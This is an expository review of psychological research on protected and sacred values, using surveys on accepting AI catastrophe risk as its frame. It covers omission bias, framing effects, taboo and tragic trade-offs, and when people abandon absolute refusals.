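# Protected values and public refusal to trade off human survival

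## What does it mean to refuse to trade off human survival?

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask people whether they would accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange for large benefits. A 2025 survey asked Australians whether they would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that half would not.

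Psychologists have studied refusals like this since the 1990s, though mostly refusals to trade forests, endangered species, body organs or votes. They attribute the strictest refusals to protected values, which people say nobody should trade for any amount of other goods, especially money. Researchers first came across these values by accident, when they asked how much money would make up for a loss such as that of a nature reserve and some people answered that no amount would. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues in *Attending to Moral Values*, these people saw the offer as a bribe and rejected it on moral grounds.

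Human survival seems the most obvious candidate for a protected value. It is harder to tell whether a "no" in a survey expresses such a value, because people can refuse the same trade-off for different reasons and some of the surveys are not about survival.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Human extinction is the death of all humans, whereas even a global catastrophe may leave survivors who can rebuild. The Australian question was about catastrophic risk. Noetel mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes among the things that forecasters fear, and either could kill a great many people without killing everyone. The half who refused the bargain were therefore refusing a risk of catastrophe, not necessarily of extinction. Most people who refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe would probably also refuse a 1% chance of extinction, but we can't tell from this question how many of those who accepted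 would have refused if it had used the word "extinction".

An earlier round of the same survey series did use that word. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that about one in three people in that round thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Their estimates of how likely extinction is don't show how much risk of it they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the question combined the two outcomes, so we can't tell how much of that 5% is extinction.

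### Four reasons for saying no

Suppose that four people turn down the Australian bargain.

Anna highly values a stable climate and 20 more years, but not enough to accept a 1-in-100 chance of disaster. She might accept that risk for 50 more years, or accept a 1-in-10,000 risk for the original benefits.

Ben does not believe the odds. When told the risk is 1%, he suspects it is 10%, or he doubts that the benefits will ever arrive. Many people are probably like Ben, since only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Experimenters can try to remove this distrust. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to act as a regulator deciding on a genetically engineered wheat, and told them to suppose that the probabilities came from the most objective source they could imagine. Even then, in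 16% of cases, participants endorsed the statement that the wheat would be acceptable if they were certain of no harm, but that they could never be certain.

Carla objects to who is deciding. The risk would fall on everybody, including children and people in countries that build no AI, and nobody has asked their permission. She might accept the same odds for herself alone, as patients do when they agree to an operation, or for humanity if everyone had consented.

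Only Dev has a protected value in the strict sense, because Dev thinks no benefit could ever justify risking human survival, no matter how good the evidence about the odds is or who consents.

All four would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question at a single price. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the benefits and the odds, or ask for reasons. Baron and Leshner asked for reasons in an experiment with 50 people, most of them students, who judged 15 actions such as cutting down an old-growth forest or executing minors. Participants could mark as many statements as they liked. The most common, marked in 38% of cases, was Dev's answer, that they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In 28% of cases, they called the action unacceptable as a general rule but wanted exceptions when people were sure enough. In 9%, they thought that justified cases exist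 but that people cannot recognise them, so it is best never to act. None of the 15 actions put human survival at stake, though dropping an atom bomb came closest.

### Protected values and sacred values

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as those that "resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic values". A trade-off rate is the amount of one good that a person must receive to give up a unit of another. Someone who will work an extra hour for $30, but not for $29, has a trade-off rate of $30 per hour of free time. For a protected value, Baron and Leshner explain, the rate is infinite because no amount of the other good is enough. Lim and Baron give the example of a person who, when asked how many animal species should be allowed to die out each year, answers that none should, under any circumstances.

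Researchers usually detect a protected value by asking a question, set out by Iliev and colleagues, with three possible answers. The person can say that she does not oppose the action, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits. The last answer counts as a protected value. The Australian question named particular benefits, whereas the three-answer question covers every benefit a person could think of.

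The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the same refusals, prefers the term "sacred value" and means something slightly different by it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one to which a moral community openly or tacitly gives "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members must not even compare it with ordinary goods. A sacred value need not be religious; the paper's examples include racial equality.

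The two definitions differ in who holds the value and in how much is off limits. A person can hold a protected value that nobody around her shares, whereas a sacred value belongs to a group. A protected value rules out making the exchange, while a sacred value rules out even weighing it. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, had already separated comparisons that people find difficult for lack of practice from comparisons that people find wrong to make at all. A man who works out what a friendship is worth to him in dollars has done some damage, even if he then decides to keep the friend. A person who studies the Australian bargain with care and answers "never" has a protected value for survival. If she finds it indecent even to be asked, she is treating survival as sacred in Tetlock's sense.

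In practice, researchers measure sacred values and protected values in much the same way. Scientific American describes a study of Iran's nuclear programme that classed people as holding a sacred value if they said disarmament should not happen however great the benefits. This is nearly word for word the test for a protected value. Both terms also concern what people say they would accept (their expressed preferences). Tetlock and colleagues point out that people's actual choices (their revealed preferences) may contradict what they say.

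### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

How people react to a trade-off depends on whether it involves protected values. In a routine trade-off, both sides are ordinary goods, as in paying a cleaner. A taboo trade-off sets a protected value against an ordinary good. Tetlock and colleagues had participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. A tragic trade-off has a protected value on both sides. In another version of the story, the hospital has one liver and two dying boys. Participants were much angrier at a director who chose the money over Johnny than at one who chose the other boy.

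The Australian bargain does not fit neatly into any of these categories. If it had offered higher incomes in return for the risk, it would clearly have been a taboo trade-off. But it offered longer life and relief from climate change, which many people would count as matters of life and death, so it comes close to a tragic trade-off. Refusing it therefore meant more than declining to sell human safety for money. People also seem more willing to give up a protected value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain. Baron and Leshner note that some people who would not destroy a forest for economic gain would destroy it to prevent a loss. The Australian offer combined the two, since 20 extra years of life are a gain and ending climate change averts a loss.

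### Judging by results and judging by rules

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Jonathan Baron, the psychologist behind much of the work on protected values, adopts one version of it, utilitarianism, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*. Utilitarianism tells people to choose whatever has the best overall consequences for everyone, balancing one person's gains against another's losses. Deontology, by contrast, holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

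Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values come from deontological rules about action. For example, people with a protected value for forests tend to say that they should not buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would have no effect on the price or on anyone else's conduct. The purchase would still break a rule against taking part in the destruction of forests. A person could hold a similar rule about survival, perhaps "do not gamble with everyone's lives", and would then refuse the gamble however large the possible benefit.

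Protected values match rules less closely than this suggests. Baron grants that following a simple rule, such as the one against killing noncombatants, may sometimes be better even when breaking it seems best. A refusal that sounds like pure principle can therefore rest on a judgement about results, namely that people who make exceptions usually regret them. Iliev and colleagues go further, arguing from their own studies that people with protected values care about both acts and outcomes. They find it odd to suppose that the people most offended by pollution don't care how much of it there is.

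### From 1% to one in a billion

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10. Expected deaths are calculated the same way. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight.

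Now take a person who judges the survey's bargain by its expected value. Let B stand for how good the benefits would be in her eyes, C for how bad the disaster would be on the same scale, and p for the probability of the disaster. Assume that the benefits arrive only if the disaster does not. She accepts when

(1 − p) × B > p × C,

which is the same as saying that C is less than (1 − p)/p times B. At a probability of 1% that multiple is 99. Her refusal shows that the disaster is, to her, at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good, and it shows nothing more. If she thinks it 1,000 times as bad, she will refuse at 1% and accept at one in 10,000. To refuse at one in a billion she would have to think it about a billion times as bad. Only if C is infinite does she refuse at every probability above zero, because any fraction of infinity, however small, is still infinite.

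The formula also shows why the near-universal refusal to accept certain extinction is weak evidence of a protected value. When p is 1, nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits, so the left-hand side is zero and she refuses even if she dreads the disaster only slightly.

People who say they would never trade a life for money still cross the street to collect $1,000, at some small risk of death. Baron and Leshner use this example to argue that an infinite value, if people meant it, should hold at low probabilities as well as high ones. They add that the argument is stronger for policies, because applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. An activity with a 1% chance of disaster each year would have about a 63% chance of ending in disaster within a century.

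Their experiments suggest that most people do not mean it so literally. In the wheat study, 49 participants judged harms that ranged from stomach aches to deaths from allergy and the loss of wild species. The researchers counted an answer as a protected value if the participant said that a given harm was unacceptable at any probability, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without harm. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10,000,000, participants approved the wheat in 43% of the cases where they had given such an answer. Approval fell to 28% at 1 in 100,000, to 10% at 1 in 1,000 and to 8% at 1 in 10. In a second study, people with protected values accepted a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of a single instance of harm more than half the time.

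Baron and Leshner caution that participants may have kept an infinite value and treated one in ten million as zero, in which case they are unusual in how they handle small probabilities. The samples were also small, and nobody in either study had to consider the end of humanity, where people might well keep refusing at lower odds than they did over wheat. To find out who has a protected value for human survival, a researcher would have to keep lowering the odds of extinction and count the people who never accepted the trade.

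## How do protected values show themselves in people's choices?

If protected values come from rules about what a person may do, as Baron and Spranca argued, then people who hold them should judge and choose differently from people who merely dislike an outcome. For example, clearing one acre breaks the rule "do not clear old-growth forest", and so does clearing five. In an example from Iliev and colleagues, an ardent environmentalist might therefore call the smaller clearing just as wrong as the larger one. Psychologists use the term "quantity insensitivity" for judging a small violation of a value to be as bad as a large one.

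A rule of this kind also governs each person's own conduct, so people should care especially about their own part in a violation. Baron and Spranca called this agent relativity. In one of their studies, they asked people whether they had a greater obligation to stop their own government from allowing something than to stop a foreign government, if they had equal influence over both. Someone who cared only about results would feel equally obligated in both cases.

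Baron and Spranca also expected people with protected values to see the rule as a moral obligation, to get angry at the thought of a trade, and to deny, through wishful thinking, that a trade is necessary. In five studies, they found that all of these signs were associated with resistance to trade-offs.

Lim and Baron tested similar predictions in 1996 on 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The students answered the usual three-option question about protected values for each of 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries and logging untouched forests. They chose "never" in 54.5% of cases, and in another 28.8% they opposed the action but were open to trade-offs. The table compares these two kinds of answer, both from people who opposed the action.

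| Statement | Opposed, open to trade-offs | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% agree | 36% agree |
| Investing in a company or government that does this is wrong | 51% | 84% |
| This would be wrong even where everyone approved of it | 62% | 87% |
| People must try to stop this, whether or not they think so | 58% | 83% |
| Those who call this necessary are only serving themselves | 60% | 85% |
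| Thinking about this makes me angry (average, from 1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.29 |

On most statements, the columns are at least 25 percentage points apart. The gap is smallest for quantity. As the theory predicts, people with protected values were less likely to think that doubling the number of offenders made things worse, but more than a third of them still thought so. Among the American students, the gap was only three points (39% against 42%). The statement is also about how many people do something, which is not quite the same as how much damage they do.

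Many people ignore quantity without having a protected value. Iliev and colleagues mention surveys in which people said they would pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments to test possible explanations for answers like these.

The other signs seem better supported, with some reservations. The average anger of people with protected values was only just above the midpoint of the scale. The statement about self-interest is an indirect test of denial, since someone can think loggers are greedy and still admit that saving the forest means giving something up.

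### Harm from acting and harm from standing by

The students in Lim and Baron's study gave opinions about actions. Other experiments made people choose between causing one harm by acting and allowing another by doing nothing. Many people judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) told people about John, a tennis player who thinks he can beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it just before John can recommend it, and John keeps quiet. Ten of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and nobody thought he behaved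 worse when he kept quiet.

In an earlier study, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. According to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), most people set their limit well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit in this group was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

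Suppose a million parents have a limit of 5 and the vaccine kills 6 children in 10,000. All of them refuse it, and 1,000 children die of flu. If they had all accepted, the vaccine would have killed 600.

People were much less reluctant to vaccinate when the researchers said that the children the vaccine would kill were those who would otherwise have died of flu. So they seem to have been troubled by the thought of killing a child who would have lived. Their reluctance rose when the researchers said that the vaccine endangered only a particular group of children and that no test could identify them, even though the overall risk was the same.

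In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues studied decisions about real children rather than imaginary ones. They mailed 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that mothers with omission bias tended to be more resistant to the vaccine. But subscribers to such a magazine may have thought about vaccines more than most parents, and a mother who had already refused the vaccine might have adopted the reasoning afterwards to defend her decision.

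*Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) reports three experiments that connect omission bias with protected values. In one scenario, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam, then gave the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open it.

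Ritov and Baron took the largest number of species a person would wipe out by opening the dam to save 20, and divided it by 20 to get a score. Someone who wants as few extinctions as possible would open the dam even if it wiped out 19 species, and scores 0.95. Someone who stops at 5 would let 20 species die out rather than wipe out 6, and scores 0.25. Someone who refuses to cause even one extinction scores zero. Bartels and Medin explain in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* that a low score counts as both omission bias and insensitivity to quantity, and that people with protected values scored lower than people without them.

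The pattern also appeared in a scenario where sending a food convoy to a larger refugee camp would save 1,000 people from starving but cause 100 people at a smaller camp to die. *The Omission Strategy* (2011) uses a similar choice to illustrate the tendency to prefer inaction, and calls the effect "highly replicable in the laboratory". Ritov and Baron also looked for signs that people with protected values care less about how many harmful acts take place, but found only a weak tendency, in two of the three experiments.

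### Protected values that demand action

Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, objected that people can show a bias in only one direction in the dam scenario. Anyone who accepts fewer than 19 or 20 extinctions to prevent 20 counts as biased against acting, whatever the reason. Showing the opposite bias would mean accepting more than 20, which would be absurd.

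In an unpublished study, they had also repeated Ritov and Baron's procedure and found the same link between protected values and omission bias. The link looked like evidence of a rule against acting, but most of the explanations people gave didn't support that reading. In one scenario, people could save 1,000 square miles of old-growth forest from loggers by giving up 100 square miles of a national park. Those who declined seldom said that giving up the park would break a moral prohibition. They more often said that the park might have historical or sentimental value, or that they had a duty to protect national parks from loggers.

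Tanner and Medin therefore designed an experiment in which people could favor either acting or doing nothing. They gave 78 American undergraduates four environmental problems. In one problem, polluted drinking water had endangered 720 children, and a vaccine could help but sometimes had fatal side effects. In one version of it, vaccinating would save the health of 240 children for certain, while doing nothing would give a one-third chance of saving all 720 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Both options therefore save 240 children on average. In other versions, vaccinating was the gamble and doing nothing had the certain outcome.

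Tanner and Medin also varied the wording. Some students read that 240 children would be saved, and others read that 480 would be harmed, which describes the same outcome. People tend to prefer the sure thing when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses, which psychologists call a framing effect. Tanner and Medin reasoned that if people with protected values follow rules about acts, the wording should affect them less.

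People with protected values tended to favour action more than others did. In the drinking-water problem, 74% of them chose to vaccinate, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was similar for cleaning up toxic chemicals and for installing filters to cut carbon emissions, but there was almost none for a law to limit genetically engineered crops (46% against 41%).

To test framing, Tanner and Medin compared 31 students who had three or four protected values with 21 who had none or one. The table shows how often each group chose to act.

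| Group and wording | Acting brings a sure result | Acting is a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Few protected values, gains | 69% | 13% |
| Few protected values, losses | 31% | 69% |
| Many protected values, gains | 80% | 56% |
| Many protected values, losses | 69% | 58% |

Students with few protected values switched between the sure thing and the gamble when the wording changed, while students with many hardly did. Only about five students with few protected values answered each version of the questionnaire, so the exact percentages in the top two rows are not very reliable.

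The preference for action is less surprising given how Tanner and Medin identified protected values. Baron's question is about causing harm, such as making fish species extinct, whereas Tanner and Medin asked about helping, such as cleaning up the chemicals. They counted it as a sign of a protected value if someone answered that people should do this however small the benefits. We would expect those who gave that answer to favour the clean-up. The experiment also put students in charge, for example as head of the factory that had caused the pollution, and Tanner and Medin acknowledge that such roles may create a duty to act.

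So the experiment shows that some people treat a duty to help as absolute, but it doesn't refute Ritov and Baron's finding about people who think it wrong to cause a certain harm. Students with many protected values mentioned duties to act more often than other students did in their written reasons, but they didn't mention prohibitions more often.

Baron and Ritov doubt that absolute duties of this kind are common. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, they point out that a ban on an omission amounts to an order to act, and that such orders could create infinite obligations. A person can obey "never destroy a forest" by staying at home, but obeying "always save forests, however little good it does" would take up all her time and money. Yet a duty to act can be narrower. The head of a factory can feel absolutely bound to clean up its waste without feeling bound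 to clean up everyone else's. Baron and Ritov also found the link between protected values and omission bias again.

In *Influence of deontological versus consequentialist orientations on act choices and framing effects*, Tanner, Medin and Iliev (2007) repeated the experiment online with 248 people, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland. This time they measured protected values with several statements, and separately measured how much people cared about duties and about consequences. People with strong protected values again preferred to act, choosing action about 60% of the time, compared with a little over 40% for the rest.

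The immunity to framing did not fully hold up. Only people who gave little weight to consequences were immune, whether or not they had strong protected values. People with strong protected values who also cared about consequences showed large framing effects. Such people were not rare, because concern for duties was almost unrelated to concern for consequences. Strong protected values went with a concern for duty, as Baron and Spranca would expect, but not with indifference to consequences.

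### Two ways of asking about the same dam

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenged the vaccine research, arguing that nobody had convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate or that such a reluctance would be a bias. In one of their studies, they asked people about vaccination at several levels of risk instead of for a single limit, and found no omission bias. They did not ask about protected values, so Bartels and Medin used their method to see how people with protected values would respond.

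Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates Ritov and Baron's scenarios about the dam, the food convoy and the forest. Half answered the original question about the largest harm they would cause. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would open the dam if doing so wiped out 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. Everyone then answered Baron's question about causing harm, so this experiment, unlike Tanner and Medin's, identified protected values in the same way as the earlier work.

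The two formats gave opposite results. When students had to name a limit, those with more protected values set lower limits (a correlation of −0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1). When they answered yes or no, those with more protected values accepted more harm for the sake of the larger number (a correlation of 0.38). The difference was not statistically reliable for the food convoy, where few students lacked a protected value and could serve as a comparison. Protected values on unrelated matters, such as jailing people for nonviolent political views, were only weakly related to the answers. The pattern therefore seems to come more from caring about the thing at stake than from a general fondness for rules.

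Bartels and Medin think the format directs people's attention. A request for a limit makes people think about whether they should cause any harm at all. A list of numbers suggests that some trade is expected, and people who care deeply about fish then try to save as many species as they can. They compare this to selling an heirloom. The owner may be unwilling to part with it at any price, but once she decides to sell, the same attachment makes her hold out for the best price. Bartels and Medin had no independent evidence that attention was the cause, and said they would look for it.

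Bartels (2008) provided some support. When people judged a harmful decision by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they believed in moral rules. When they judged both available choices side by side, the total harm influenced them, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not.

The scoring is a problem, though, because Bartels and Medin measured sensitivity to quantity by the highest level of harm that a student accepted. A student who said yes at every level up to 18 species got the top score, but might have said yes to any number. Likewise, a student who said no every time got the lowest score. Baron made this point, and Bartels and Medin mention it in a footnote. Their experiment is better evidence that people with protected values became willing to cause harm for a greater good than that they paid close attention to the amount of harm.

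Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, came closer to testing sensitivity to quantity by varying the size of the harm and asking 76 adults how much they would need in return. One question asked how many of their own country's soldiers would have to be saved to justify killing a given number of foreign civilians with a nuclear bomb. The number of civilians ranged from 75,000 to 525,000 for some participants and varied much less for others. People without protected values adjusted their answers to the wider range, while people with protected values did not. But the comparison rests on a handful of answers. People gave a number for only about 3% of the protected values in this task, and nearly everyone else with a protected value answered that the trade was never acceptable.

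Poliquin's other figures show that people don't say "never" only to the greatest harms. He counted people as having a protected value against an action if they could not imagine any case in which it was acceptable. By that test, 72% had a protected value against dumping factory waste into a river, but only 41% had one against dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian population. Presumably few people think the river matters more, but it is probably easier to imagine a bomb ending a terrible war than dumped waste doing some great good.

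### Prohibitions, duties and human survival

Much of the disagreement between these experiments disappears once we separate prohibitions from duties. Someone who believes that nobody may cause an extinction has a reason not to open the dam, while someone who believes that a polluter must always clean up has a reason to act. Both care about what they themselves do. Tanner and colleagues think the safest general conclusion is that people with protected values are sensitive to the difference between acting and not acting.

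Bartels and Medin's results are harder to reconcile with a fixed rule. When they changed only the format of the question, people with protected values went from setting lower limits than everyone else to setting higher ones. The samples were small, with 37 students answering in each format, but a strong bias against harmful action does not seem to be a constant feature of protected values. Baron and Ritov's *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* discusses a rival explanation for part of the bias, which is that people sometimes favour whatever is normal. This can look like omission bias when doing nothing is also normal.

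People may likewise hold either a prohibition or a duty about human survival. An AI system might have a 1% chance of causing human extinction but remove a 3% chance that an engineered virus causes it. Someone whose rule is "never gamble with everyone's lives" would refuse to build the system, much as some parents refused the vaccine. Someone who believes that people must do whatever they can to save humanity would build it. If the system's only benefit were wealth, both would refuse, so a survey using only that case could not distinguish them.

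The survey's format might also affect people's answers. Asking people for the highest chance of extinction they would accept is like asking for the largest number of fish species they would wipe out. If Bartels and Medin are right about attention, people with protected values would answer "none" to the extinction question more often than they would reject every option on a list of odds.

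## Why does the offer of a trade anger people, and when do they give way?

To explain why some trades offend people, Fiske and Tetlock give the example of a man who asks his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner at her house. However reasonable the price, he will hurt her, because he is treating her as if she ran a restaurant. The same meal would call for payment in a restaurant and a return invitation at a friend's house.

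According to their theory, people organise their relationships in four ways:

- In communal sharing, members of a group share what they have without keeping count, as many families do.
- In authority ranking, people have higher or lower standing, as in an army.
- In equality matching, people keep things even, as colleagues do when they take turns driving to work.
- In market pricing, people compare unlike things by a ratio, such as a price or a wage.

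A trade becomes taboo when it applies the rules of one kind of relationship to something that people govern by the rules of another. Suppose four colleagues take turns driving, and a newcomer with a Mercedes offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because her car is more comfortable. The others will probably resent the offer, even though they weighed comfort against money when they bought their own cars.

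Fiske and Tetlock suggest that most cultures value the four kinds of relationship in the order listed, with communal sharing at the top. The further down the list a trade moves something, the more it offends, so the worst trades put a price on what people think they should share or give freely. One of their examples is an offer of $200,000 to a beneficiary of your choice if you kill yourself. Trades that move something up the list offend much less. Most people are happy to buy a birthday present for someone but would not sell one they had received. Among the Moose of Burkina Faso, mourners may buy a goat to give at a funeral, and the officiants who receive it may eat it or breed from it, but they must not sell it. When one officiant sold some animals, everyone feared he would suffer for it and perhaps die.

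Much of this is still theory. Fiske and Tetlock support it with examples from many cultures and some pilot data, and they accept that the order varies from place to place. The theory also doesn't predict which rules people will apply to something new, though Fiske and Tetlock expect them to argue by analogy with familiar cases. People who compare AI risk to national defence, which Fiske and Tetlock list among the benefits that communities share, would find it offensive to put a price on it, while people who compare it to the risk of car accidents might see a routine trade-off.

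The offence also depends on somebody stating the trade openly. Every society has to decide how much to spend on saving lives, and Fiske and Tetlock think officials escape blame for these decisions by delaying them, passing them to someone else or describing them vaguely. Survey questions about what chance of extinction would be worth accepting make the trade explicit.

### The hospital director who thought too long

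Tetlock and colleagues studied two reactions to taboo trade-offs. Moral outrage combines anger, harsh judgements of a person's character and a wish to punish. In moral cleansing, people act to reaffirm a value after merely thinking about trading it away.

In the early 1990s, researchers asked students from campus political groups about ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and about taboo trades, such as buying and selling votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo trades. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo trades. Libertarians, who tend to think that consenting adults may trade whatever they like, hardly minded, though the study included only 12 of them.

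The students also said how willing they were to help a campaign against auctioning adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were more willing if they had just read the list of taboo trades (about 5.6 out of 7) than if they had not yet seen it (about 4.4).

Responses to the story about Johnny's liver transplant showed that people object even to thinking about a taboo trade-off. The 228 participants read that Robert, the hospital director, had to choose either between Johnny and the money or between Johnny and the other boy. Some read that he found the choice easy and decided quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time. The table shows the participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

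| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, gives up the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money, lets Johnny die | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny, lets the other boy die | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy, lets Johnny die | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought worse of Robert for hesitating between Johnny's life and money, even if he went on to save Johnny. But when he had to choose between Johnny and another boy, they thought better of him for hesitating, whichever boy he saved.

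Tetlock and colleagues had predicted this reversal. They argue that thinking for a long time shows respect for both lives in a tragic trade-off but makes the offence worse in a taboo one, because the decision-maker spends longer weighing a life against money. Participants may also have been judging Robert's character, since a man who agonises over the money was presumably tempted by it. The story always paired a slow decision with a difficult one, so we can't tell whether people minded how long he took or how hard he found the choice.

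People who read about the money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.88 against 4.06), especially if Robert had hesitated. They had done nothing wrong, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest that reading about the trade may have made them feel tainted. The researchers admit that the story may instead have persuaded people that very sick patients need more help. Both experiments measured only people's stated willingness to volunteer.

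### Money and symbolic concessions

Unlike the participants in the hospital study, who had nothing to lose by Robert's decision, the people Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* had a great deal to lose from the trades in question. The sample included 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

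The settlers, students and refugees all opposed the compromises the researchers described. Some were absolutists, who said their side should never make the concession, however great the benefit. About 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, as were 54% of the students about Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return. Around 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

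Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. Instead of money, the third had Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession was symbolic, because Israel would take in no refugees under any version.

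The added benefits made people who were not absolutists less hostile to the deals, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions, by contrast, roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut by three quarters the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so confidence probably doesn't explain the change.

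People may give way when an adversary gives up something sacred because they want to see the other side lose. Assouline and Trager (2015), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, surveyed Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza and found that approval of a settlement depended strongly on whether it was described as a negotiating defeat for the Israeli side, even though its terms stayed the same. The adversary's loss may satisfy people who feel humiliated.

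The harmful effect of material offers has more support. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* cites six later studies as evidence for it, although members of the original team wrote at least four of them.

### How often do people give way?

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people with protected values had not tried to think of exceptions. They had an interviewer ask 50 students about 13 situations, such as testing cosmetics on baby rabbits. In 57% of cases, the students said the action was unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to think of benefits that would justify it, they could do so about half the time, but they withdrew only 10% of their refusals.

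In a later experiment, people had to write their exceptions down. Of 51 refusals, they withdrew 17. They kept another 16 even though they had just described an exception. In the other 18 cases, they could not think of a great enough benefit, or explained why nobody would ever need to make such a trade. People who looked for exceptions to half of their values were as absolute as before about the other half, so the exercise did not make them more flexible in general.

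Most of the exceptions people came up with were tragic trade-offs rather than exchanges for money. They involved giving something up to save more of the same thing, such as some lives to save more lives. Participants may have got the idea from the experiment, though, because they had been asked earlier about trades of this kind.

The table compares these results with those from other prompts.

| Study | Prompt | Refusals that gave way |
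|---|---|---|
| Baron and Leshner | Think of a benefit that would justify the action (interview) | 10% |
| Baron and Leshner | Write down such a benefit | 33% |
| Baron and Leshner | Approve a new wheat with a certain benefit and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of harm | 43% |
| Poliquin | Accept or reject a specific trade | 17% |
| Poliquin | Name the terms of an acceptable trade | 3% |

People gave way most often when the harm was very unlikely. They may have treated a one in ten million chance as zero, but in the wheat study, approval fell from 43% to 13% when the benefit had only a 10% chance of arriving. If the harm had counted for nothing, even a small chance of a benefit would have been worth having, so either these people were still weighing the harm or they disliked the wheat for some other reason.

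Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125, to test for the quantity insensitivity that earlier studies had reported. People responded to the amount about as much when they had a protected value as when they did not.

The order of the questions mattered too. People with protected values accepted 36% of the harms when they judged specific risks first, but only 18% when they answered the questions about protected values first. Perhaps they tried to be consistent with a principle they had just stated, though Baron and Leshner found the result hard to interpret. Poliquin similarly suggests that the gap between his two prompts arose because asking people to name terms reminded them that they could answer "never".

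People could also usually resolve a conflict between two protected values. Baron and Leshner asked them to imagine being a president who had to choose which of two programmes to cut, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil-rights laws. In about two-thirds of the cases where people had protected both programmes, they thought neither cut would be immoral if it spared the other. But in 23% of these cases, compared with 12% for ordinary values, they said such choices can always be avoided.

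Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This description fits some answers better than others, since respondents maintained more than half of the refusals after every prompt in the table.

### Describing the trade differently

If people are less angry when both sides of a trade involve a life, then describing a taboo trade-off as a tragic one should make it more acceptable. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept taboo trade-offs after someone presents them as tragic or routine.

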